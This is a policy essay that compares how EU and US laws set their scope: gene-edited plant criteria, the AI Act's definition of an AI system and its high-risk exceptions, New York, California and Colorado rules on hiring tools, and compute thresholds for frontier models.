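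The critics objected mainly to the numerical criteria. In a passage that Inf'OGM quotes, ANSES wrote that the 20-nucleotide threshold "has not been shown to be particularly relevant" for judging whether a plant is equivalent to a conventional one. ANSES (2024) also found no justification for allowing deletions of any length, and criticised the criteria for not being linked to risk. Several governments shared the concern about risk, according to a 2024 paper from the Council of the European Union.

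Parliament asked EFSA to respond. In July 2024 EFSA's expert panel on GMOs published *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I*, which relied largely on the panel's earlier opinions. The panel concluded that plants with the types and numbers of genetic changes in the proposal already exist through spontaneous mutation or random mutagenesis. It therefore considered it scientifically justified to treat category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional plants in their genetic changes and potential risks.

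EFSA's evidence is a good response to the objection that the limits are too high to reflect conventional breeding, because 20 mutations is a modest number if irradiated plants can carry thousands. But it does not explain why the limit should be 20 instead of 10 or 40. Twenty random mutations, most of which may have no effect, also differ from 20 edits that a breeder has chosen for their effects. ANSES was therefore right that the numbers are poor measures of risk, although it had not assessed the risks itself and did not show that plants within the limits are dangerous.

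Both the seed industry and Greenpeace overstated what the agencies had found. Euroseeds, the industry's trade association, titled its summary of the opinion *EFSA reaffirms safety of NGTs amid ongoing debate with ANSES* (2024), but a plant that is no riskier than a conventional one is not necessarily safe. In Greenpeace's *EU food safety watchdog backs controversial Commission plan on new GMO plants* (2024), a campaigner objected that EFSA had contradicted national agencies. The disagreement is a reason to look at the evidence, but it does not show which agency is right.

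### What the seed industry won and lost

The industry won most of what it had wanted in 2014. A developer with a category 1 plant avoids the GMO risk assessment, the consumer label and national cultivation bans, and can keep its patents. The regulation also uses two of the NBT Platform's main ideas, that a change which could have occurred naturally deserves lighter treatment and that 20 nucleotides is a meaningful limit. But the industry had taken that number from official experts whose work the Commission also had, so its use in the regulation is weaker evidence of industry influence than it seems. The industry supported the exemption, but the evidence does not show that it wrote the criteria.

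The industry lost the argument that edited plants are not GMOs. The regulation keeps the 2001 definition and describes an NGT plant as a "genetically modified plant", but lifts most of the duties for category 1. Companies must still apply for category 1 status and label their seed, and plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides are excluded. Seed World's *EU NGT Regulation* complains that the 20-nucleotide limit may make category 1 too narrow. This seems inconsistent with the 94% estimate, although that estimate used the earlier draft, which excluded no traits. The complaint makes more sense for the complicated edits that breeders may want to make in future.

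The Commission can change the numerical criteria by delegated act, without new legislation. It must first publish a report showing that the existing criteria no longer reflect what nature or conventional breeding can produce, and either Parliament or the Council can block the change. The regulation gives it no such power over the two excluded traits. A company that wants category 1 to include plants with 25 inserted nucleotides can therefore lobby the Commission with scientific evidence, but one that wants it to include herbicide-tolerant wheat needs a new law.

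Companies will have a chance to influence the details sooner than that. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules further rules on how to prove that a plant meets the criteria, with public feedback on a draft in 2027 and adoption in early 2028. One open question is how to count an edit that appears in several copies of the same gene, which Annex I, the list of criteria, does not specify.

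The 2001 definition has lasted 25 years, partly because it covers a broad class of organisms and lists techniques only as examples. Correcting it has also been slow. The new regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but does not apply until July 17, 2028, and the European Commission confirms that edited plants remain under the old rules until then. A breeder who had mildew-resistant wheat ready when the Court ruled in 2018 will have waited ten years to sell it without a GMO authorisation.

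## The definition of an AI system in the EU AI Act

The European Union's GMO directive combines a broad definition with lists of techniques, and the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act did much the same. The Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as deciding who can get a loan. A firm can therefore stay out of most of the Act by showing either that its product is not an "AI system" or that the product's use is not high-risk.

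### The 2021 draft and its list of techniques

The Commission defined an AI system as software that a developer had built with at least one listed technique and that could, for "human-defined objectives", generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The list was in an annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, and had three entries:

- Machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from data.
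- Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written down.
- Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The list of AI techniques in the Commission's 2021 proposal was meant to be complete, unlike the list in the GMO directive, which only gives examples. The Commission could have updated it without new legislation. The third entry, which included statistical approaches, made the definition very broad. A spreadsheet that forecasts ice-cream sales from past temperatures would probably have counted as an AI system, because it uses statistics to make a prediction.

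The spreadsheet's owner would have had almost no obligations, because forecasting ice-cream sales is not a high-risk use. The broad definition mattered for simple programs that banks, employers and public authorities used for purposes on the high-risk list.

### What governments and companies asked for

National governments sent the Council their written comments in autumn 2021. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of these comments, shows wide agreement that the definition was too broad. Austria said the definition would classify almost any modern software as AI. Portugal called it "absurdly vague", and Slovakia doubted that any true AI system used only the techniques in the third entry. In a companion table, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland worried that the definition could cover ordinary automated processes.

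Poland wanted the definition to exclude "statistical techniques and regressive logic", by which it presumably meant regression. Czechia wanted to exclude linear and "logical" (presumably logistic) regression because it considered such methods less risky than complex, autonomous systems. Denmark wanted the definition to require some autonomy, and the preamble to state that software automating codified rules is not AI. Spain suggested the phrase "machine-based system".

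Denmark also questioned whether the Commission should be able to change such a basic definition by itself. This power would have let officials add new techniques quickly, but also extend the law to products that legislators had never considered.

These governments had a stake in the definition, since their own agencies used the software in question. Belgium mentioned police search engines and its Immigration Office, and Finland did not want the Act to unnecessarily burden public bodies that already used rule-based programs.

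Companies' requests on this point are harder to trace. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, draws on lobbying documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests, but most of those it quotes concern general-purpose AI. The report does cite critics who said Google had long wanted a narrow definition. The US government also complained of an "over-inclusive" definition in an unofficial paper it sent to the Council in September 2022. Schyns notes that the concerns in that paper matched the priorities of Silicon Valley firms.

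Banks and insurers use statistics to score borrowers and price policies, so they had an obvious motive to change the third entry, but that isn't evidence that they did.

### How the Council narrowed the definition

On November 29, 2021, the Slovenian government, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a new version. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a system counted as an AI system only if it inferred how to achieve its objectives "using learning, reasoning or modelling" and used a technique from the annex. According to the accompanying note, the change was meant to exclude "more traditional software systems", and the drafters based it on governments' written comments and Council discussions.

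This is strong evidence that governments caused the change. Companies may have persuaded some of those governments first, but that is hard to check because Council diplomats did not have to disclose their meetings with lobbyists. The American paper cannot explain this version, because it came out ten months later.

Six days earlier, the digital rights group Access Now had warned in *EU policy makers* (2021) that governments were about to turn the Act into a "paper tiger". It cited AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, which had reported that day that the Council planned to narrow the definition drastically. Access Now objected that the new wording would exclude many systems that already seriously affected people's rights and prospects.

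This is the best argument against narrowing the definition, because someone who is refused a loan is no better off if the program that refused her was simple. The Dutch government replied that the high-risk categories were also broad, so a broad definition would impose duties on programs that posed minimal risk. That concern was reasonable, but shortening the high-risk list could also have addressed it.

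The November version was less drastic than its critics feared. It kept the annex, and a regression-based program might still have counted as an AI system because a regression is a kind of model. The Council narrowed the definition more in December 2022, when it dropped statistics as a separate category and adopted one that, according to a summary on JD Supra, was limited to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

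Joanna Bryson, a professor who studies AI and ethics, thought the Council's narrow definition made it "way too easy to argue at length in court for excluding a system", Schyns reports. A firm could use such an argument to delay enforcement even if it eventually lost.

### From the OECD's wording to Article 3(1)

*The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act* (Boone, 2025) describes the definition as a core and complex question throughout the Act's drafting. The European Parliament first considered a definition based on one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2023 it voted for wording close to that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In November the OECD revised its definition, adding the word "infers". EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December and used the revised wording almost unchanged.

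| | Commission, 2021 | Council, November 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Software | A system | A machine-based system | A machine-based system |
| Techniques | Any in the annex | Learning, reasoning or modelling, with a technique in the annex | None named | None named |
| Inference | Not mentioned | Infers how to achieve objectives | Not mentioned | Infers how to generate outputs |
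| Autonomy | Only in the preamble | Only in the preamble | Varying levels | Varying levels |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |

The article no longer mentions techniques, but Recital 12 of the preamble lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches among those that allow a system to infer. It also says that the definition should not cover "simpler traditional software systems" or systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

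Spain and Denmark got much of the wording they had requested, but "machine-based" and "autonomy" were also in the OECD's definition, so the match is weak evidence of the two countries' influence. The exclusion for human-written rules is stronger evidence, because it closely resembles the statement Denmark had wanted in the preamble and the OECD's definition contains nothing like it.

Removing the annex also removed the Commission's power to update it. The Commission can still explain the definition in guidelines, but these are not binding.

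### The Commission's guidelines

*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) divides the definition into seven elements. An AI system must be machine-based, have some autonomy, pursue objectives, infer how to generate outputs, produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and be able to influence its surroundings. The seventh element, the ability to adapt after release, is optional. The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025, the month the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them in July.

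Most of these elements exclude very little. Any computer program is machine-based, and a program is autonomous enough if it can produce an output that no one specified exactly, even if a person enters all the data. The guidelines therefore rely on inference to separate AI from other software, but they interpret it broadly. A system can qualify because its developers used machine learning to build it, even if it learns nothing afterwards.

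They then describe four classes of software that fall outside the definition:

- Systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as a model that speeds up a weather simulation.
- Basic data processing, such as a database search for last month's customers.
- Classical heuristics (practical rules for finding a good enough answer), such as those in a traditional chess program.
- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

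The second class follows easily from recital 12, but the first is harder to justify. The guidelines acknowledge that systems in the first class can infer, and that some use machine learning, yet exclude them because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". Article 3(1) contains no such exception. The chess program is also an odd example, because it works by searching through possible moves, and the guidelines elsewhere list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that make something AI.

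### A credit score built by logistic regression

Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 old loans and knows which borrowers defaulted. Its staff decide that missed payments and debt are relevant, and a computer calculates how much weight to give each. This is logistic regression, and the result might be:

z = −3 + 0.9 × (missed payments) + 2 × (debt ÷ yearly income)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

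For an applicant who has missed one payment and owes half her yearly income, z is −3 + 0.9 + 1 = −1.1, which gives a probability of about 25%. The bank refuses anyone above 20%, so she doesn't get the loan.

Under the 2021 draft, this score was clearly an AI system, because it used a statistical approach to make a prediction. The final text probably covers it too, because under Recital 12 inference includes the ability to derive models from data, and the computer derived the weights from the old loans. The bank's staff chose the inputs and the 20% limit, but they did not define the rules "solely" by themselves.

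The guidelines make the answer less certain. They exclude systems that speed up or approximate long-established optimisation methods, and name "linear or logistic regression methods" as examples. A bank could read this as excluding logistic regression itself. It could add that banks have scored borrowers this way for decades, and that the guidelines treat many years of use as a sign of basic data processing.

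A regulator could reply that the exclusion covers only tools that make such calculations faster. The guidelines describe the exclusion as being for systems that improve computational performance, whereas the bank uses its score to judge people. The guidelines also give fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of machine learning, and the bank similarly trained its score on labelled loans.

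The regulator has the better argument, because listing credit scoring as high-risk would make little sense if the Act did not cover a standard method of doing it. But according to the guidelines, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition's meaning, so a bank could reasonably dispute this. That could lead to the long court arguments Bryson warned about.

| How the bank sets the weights | 2021 draft | Final Act | Guidelines |
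|---|---|---|---|
| A loan officer chooses them | Arguably AI, as an expert system | Not AI | Not AI |
| Logistic regression | AI | Probably AI | Unclear |
| A neural network | AI | AI | AI |

Czechia was partly right that regression poses less risk. Anyone can read the bank's formula and see why it refused the applicant, which is much harder with a neural network. But a regression can learn the same bias from the same data. If the bank used to treat people from one district unfairly and the formula includes postcodes, its weights may reproduce that treatment. The uncertainty also gives banks a reason to prefer regression to a neural network, which could make their decisions easier to explain but remove the Act's checks on bias.

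### The high-risk list and its exception

According to the guidelines, most AI systems face no requirements under the Act because their uses are not on its lists. A system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or recruitment, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Governments also argued over what Annex III should include. The Council's November 2021 version added insurance but removed police use of AI to analyse crime data. In the final Act, the insurance entry covers only life and health insurance.

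Article 6(3) lets a provider (the firm that develops a system or has it developed) decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Annex III list. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, and it must do one of four things:

- Perform a narrow procedural task.
- Improve the result of work that a person has already finished.
- Detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing a person's judgment.
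- Prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

This exception could cover a program that sorts loan applications into folders, but not the bank's credit score, because the exception never applies to systems that profile people (use personal data to evaluate them). The bank can therefore avoid the high-risk rules only by arguing that its score is not an AI system, and the guidelines are unclear on whether it is.

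The exception makes sense for the sorting program, but it relies on firms to judge their own products. A provider must document its assessment, which authorities can ask to see, and register the system in a public database.

### Are general-purpose models high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk systems is based on uses, so it does not easily fit a model that can write poems, summarise medical notes or help assess a borrower. The Council's November 2021 version exempted such general-purpose systems from the Act's requirements altogether, as Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* noted at the time. In 2022 the French government, then chairing the Council, proposed requirements for these systems, and technology companies responded.

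Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk", and that some requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". In a paper it gave EU officials that September, which *Time* published in 2023, OpenAI said that GPT-3, one of its language models, was not high-risk in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. BSA, a software trade group that Microsoft helped create, organised a letter urging EU institutions to reject the proposals.

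The companies had a reasonable case, since a developer can't check whether its model treats borrowers fairly without knowing that a bank will use it for lending, what data the bank will supply, and how the bank will use the output. But the bank can't inspect the model's training data. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, advised its members not to sign BSA's letter because the exemption would leave them with the compliance work. Green and Left members of Parliament instead proposed treating any system with undetermined uses as high-risk.

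The final Act gave general-purpose models a separate chapter, with extra duties for the most powerful ones, which it identifies partly by a computing threshold. Google and OpenAI therefore got the classification they had argued for, but Microsoft had wanted no special section. The Council's original exemption came before their 2022 papers, so the papers can't have caused it.

If a bank turns a general-purpose system into a credit scorer, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original developer has to give it technical information and help. The developer can avoid this duty, whatever customers do later, by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

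### What changed in 2026

The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Parliament approved the agreed text on June 16, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and it took effect on July 27. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed what counts as high-risk but not the definition in Article 3(1).

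The main change is to the definition of a safety component. According to the preamble, the old definition was unclear and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. Under the new one, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance does not count. But under the official text on EUR-Lex, a system whose failure would endanger health or safety is a safety component whatever its maker intended. A program that makes a factory robot work faster is therefore exempt only if a malfunction could not hurt anyone.

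Lawmakers also moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2, 2028. This spares manufacturers from following two sets of rules, but the protection now depends on the Commission writing the new requirements properly and on time.

Firms that use the Article 6(3) exception still have to register, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons. Outsiders will find it harder to spot a doubtful claim, although authorities can still request the full assessment. The Act became broader in one respect, because since December 2, 2026 it has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

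The high-risk rules also start later. The date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use when the rules start may never have to comply. If the bank starts using its credit score before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the bank later changes the design significantly.

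The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to governments that were slow to set up their supervisory bodies. Firms can hardly comply with unfinished standards, so some postponement was justified. But industry had also asked for one. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause. The eventual delay was 16 months for listed uses and a year for products.

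It is less clear who obtained the changes to scope. The preamble says that "consultations of stakeholders" showed a need for clarification, but doesn't name the stakeholders. Governments were closely involved. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects drafting suggestions and comments from 21 of them. The negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreements over the list of regulated products delayed them.

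## Automated decision tools in US state and city law

The EU's AI Act leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote. New York City, California and Colorado regulate some of the same decisions, such as hiring, but their definitions depend on how much a person takes part in the decision, so the law can cover a program at one company but not the same program at another.

Suppose 500 people apply for a job. A program scores and ranks them, and the recruiter sees only the top ten. She reads those ten applications, interviews four people and hires one, but no person considers the other 490 applicants.

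### New York's three-part test

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The statute, as quoted by Inside Privacy, covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

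The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to decide what "substantially assist" meant. Under its final rule, which the law firm Perkins Coie sets out, an employer's use of a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

- Relies solely on the tool's output, with no other factors.
- Gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- Uses the output to overrule a conclusion that came from other factors, including human judgment.

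This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the words. If an employer bases a decision half on the program's score and half on an interview, the tool is exempt because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, even though most people would say the score substantially assists the decision.

The department proposed a rule in September 2022, revised it that December and issued the final version in April 2023. The second proposal drew 175 pages of written comments, according to JD Supra. The department said comments at a January hearing had led to changes, CIO Dive reported. But the final rule defined the tools more broadly than the December proposal had, so not all the changes favoured employers. The record is therefore weak evidence that employers obtained the three-part test.

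### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits and notices as a job applicant would, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The employers were mostly firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

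The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. They may not use such a tool, or may give its score too little weight for the law to apply. Only the employer knows how its recruiters use a score, so an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another said it used such tools only for jobs outside New York.

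Employers had a reason to reach that conclusion apart from the cost of the audit, since its published results could help someone sue them. Auditors report an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 250 men and 250 women apply, and six men (2.4%) and four women (1.6%) reach the top ten, the ratio for women is about 0.67. Local Law 144 does not forbid any ratio, but under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring method may be discriminatory.

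Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fail the 0.8 test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These accounts are consistent with employers publishing good results and withholding bad ones, either by deciding that they are exempt or by staying quiet. The published ratios can't prove this, and the audited tools may have been as fair as the ratios suggest.

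More audits appeared later, but Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 reports as of early November 2024, a small number for a city of New York's size.

The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

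Some of this is bad administration that could have happened under any definition, but complaints are a particularly poor way to enforce this one. The 490 rejected applicants have no way of knowing that a program ranked them, let alone whether its score outweighed their experience. The department has since agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which is probably the only way to find out.

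### From "facilitate" to "replace" in California

California's privacy law told a state agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology but did not define the term. The agency's successive definitions required less and less human involvement for a tool to be exempt:

| Version | What the technology does |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 draft | Helps "make or execute a decision or facilitate human decisionmaking" |
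| 2024 drafts | Executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially" facilitates it |
| July 2025 rule | Replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making |

The 2023 wording also covered technology that was only part of a larger system, according to Inside Privacy. In March 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) added the word "substantially", and it kept the word in the proposal it advanced in November, Workplace Privacy Report reported. The output now had to be a "key factor" in the person's decision, according to National Law Review. Debevoise & Plimpton's *CPPA Proposed Rulemaking Package Part 2* (2025) described the definition as still broader than other regulators'.

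The board approved the final rule on July 24, 2025, Mondaq reports. A business "substantially replaces" human decision-making when it uses a tool's output to make a decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the recruiter meets those conditions, the tool is exempt even when its ranking is the most important thing she considers, though the 2024 drafts would have covered it.

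Businesses had pressed for a change like this. One commenter argued, in a letter that the California Privacy Protection Agency published, that the law let the agency regulate only automated decisions and that the phrase "substantially facilitate" would extend its power to human decisions. The argument has some force when a loan officer reads a credit score and then makes up her own mind, because she has not automated the decision, but less when she follows the score every time.

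Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* blamed "enormous pushback" from large companies and the governor for weakening the rules. The group opposed the changes, which is a reason for some caution about its account. But the agency did remove the word that the letter had attacked, which is better evidence of influence than a request alone. Some commenters wanted an even narrower definition, but in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published responses to comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency rejected the complaint that the revised wording was too broad.

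Consumer Watchdog worried that a company could now avoid the rule by having a person sign off on hundreds of automated decisions a day. Yew and colleagues describe the same tactic as "human veneers". Under the final text, a signature alone should not be enough to avoid the rule, because the reviewer has to analyse the information, but proving that a reviewer failed to do so is harder.

### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

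Colorado's 2024 law covered AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It never took effect. Legislators moved its start from February to June 30, 2026, and after a federal lawsuit the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Critics had objected from the beginning to its broad scope and its burden on businesses, according to Byte Back (2026). The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, called the original "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

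The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision. The output must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or limiting the options, and must be more than a "de minimis" factor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law applies from January 1, 2027, the same day as California's requirements, although a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

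As worded, that test is no harder to meet than "substantial factor" and may be easier. Businesses gained more from the new law's lighter duties and its long list of exemptions. An employer must disclose that it uses the technology. If it turns someone down, it must explain the technology's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

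The statute lets the attorney general clarify "materially influence" by rule, which reopened the argument over the definition. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions. The first treats a factor as de minimis only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The second treats it as de minimis whenever it is "not a substantial factor", and lets an employer point to other information that played a much larger part.

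The October draft adopted the second version, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber supported that choice, but this does not show that the Chamber caused it. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

The first version is closer to what "de minimis" normally means. The second exempts everything between a trivial factor and a substantial one. Better Markets had made a similar objection when the CFTC treated billions of dollars of swap dealing as minimal. A court might also ask why the legislature dropped "substantial factor" from the statute if it wanted the attorney general to put the phrase back.

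### Spreadsheets, filters and cut-offs

Employers' best argument against broad wording is that it would cover ordinary office software. A recruiter who sorts a spreadsheet of applicants by years of experience is processing personal information and using computation to make her decision easier. Under a literal reading of California's 2023 wording, that spreadsheet was automated decision-making technology. Applicants would learn almost nothing useful from a notice about it, and employers would have to send so many notices that people would stop reading them.

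Colorado addressed this by excluding calculators, databases, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. An employer that puts a regression in its spreadsheet may face much the same dispute as the European bank with its credit score. The law also excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. This is reasonable for a program that sorts applications by date. It is riskier for one that reduces each application to three lines, because a summary that omits an applicant's best job could keep her from getting an interview even if the program never scores her.

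The Chamber wants Colorado to go further and exclude "if-then" rules, such as a hospital's filter that rejects applicants without a nursing licence. It argues that these tools have no discretion because people set the criteria in advance. This is persuasive for the licence filter, because the hospital made the decision when it set the requirement, and applicants can understand the requirement without an audit.

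A simple filter often leaves less room for human judgment than a complicated score does. If the filter rejects applicants automatically, nobody reads their applications, whereas a recruiter can disagree with a score. As worded, California's definition fits such a filter better than it fits a machine-learning score that a recruiter checks carefully. Simple filters also produce errors when their data are wrong. A nurse whose licence is missing from a database needs the right to correct the record as much as someone with an unfair score does.

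Colorado's October draft took a middle course, according to Crenshaw. An employer can use a consistently applied cut-off as evidence that the technology did not materially influence the decision. The employer still has to argue this defence, which it would not need to do under an outright exclusion.

### The top-ten ranking under the three laws

The three laws agree more about the 490 applicants the recruiter never saw than about the ten she read:

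| Law | The 490 she never saw | The ten she read |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Covered, because the ranking was the only factor | Covered only if the ranking outweighed everything else or overruled her |
| California | Probably covered, because no person was involved | Exempt if she analysed the applications and could overrule the ranking |
| Colorado | Covered, because the ranking limited her options | Presumed covered if she saw the ranking and her decision matched it, but the employer can rebut this |

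The employer could argue that the only decision was the final hire, which the recruiter made herself. That argument should fail, because rejecting 490 people is also a decision about who gets a job. Some employers would still be exempt from California's rule, which applies only to businesses above certain sizes, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue. Colorado's law has no such limit. Even a covered employer in California may not have to let applicants opt out of the ranking if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination.

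The employer could instead show the recruiter all 500 applications, with the program's score beside each. In New York, the tool is then exempt if the employer gives the score the same weight as work experience, which takes almost no effort. In California, the recruiter must also analyse the applications. At 30 seconds each, the extra 490 would take about four hours, which is time the employer bought the program to save. The employer will be tempted to let her skim the list and hire from the top.

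Colorado's draft rules deal with this best, because they presume that a ranking influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the ranking and the result was consistent with it. The August version also covered a ranking that determined which applications the decision-maker saw. A regulator can compare rankings with results much more easily than establish what a recruiter was thinking. If a recruiter fills 50 jobs and never interviews anyone from outside the top ten, the employer should have to explain why.

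The Chamber objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A good recruiter and an accurate program will often prefer the same people, so the presumption would cover employers whose staff decide for themselves. This is true, but those employers can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter understood the job, had the authority to decide, and reviewed substantial information besides the score. Showing this mostly requires keeping records, which may be more trouble than the ranking is worth for a small employer filling one job.

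## Computing power and revenue thresholds for frontier AI

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, set their scope mostly by the amount of computing used to train a model and the developer's revenue. Whether a hiring law covers a program, by contrast, can depend on how a recruiter uses it. Legislators want frontier-model laws to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Setting the laws' scope by a model's ordinary uses would not help much with that, because a model capable of giving such help may be used almost entirely for tasks like writing emails.

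### Estimating training compute

A language model contains a large set of numbers called parameters, which the developer adjusts by running text through the model. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. This gives a standard estimate:

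training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a startup trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The startup can check the figure against its hardware. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training takes 25 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about 104 days, and costs $50 million at $2 per chip-hour. At the same price, training a model at California's threshold would cost about $140 million.

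### What each law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents. It can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. The Commission may also consider other factors, such as test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 business users, according to a 2025 report by experts appointed by California's governor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes this passage of the report in its September analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier AI bill. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

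SB 53 became law that same month. According to the California Department of Technology, operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material modification all count toward its threshold of 10²⁶. If the startup uses another 7 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the model's total rises to 1.06 × 10²⁶ and it becomes a "frontier model". Without this clause, a developer could avoid the threshold by stopping the first run just below it and finishing the training later.

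SB 53 probably doesn't cover a company that uses very little computing power to fine-tune someone else's frontier model, because it defines a "frontier developer" by the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, and a new state board could have updated its scope. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He then appointed the expert group, and in 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish information about how they manage risks.

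The bill narrowed again before it passed. The committee's September analysis lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns", and three of them concern scope:

| | SB 53 after the July 2025 committee amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | $100 million a year | $500 million a year, for the heaviest duties |
| A covered developer's smaller models | Covered | Not covered |
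| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | The Attorney General | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

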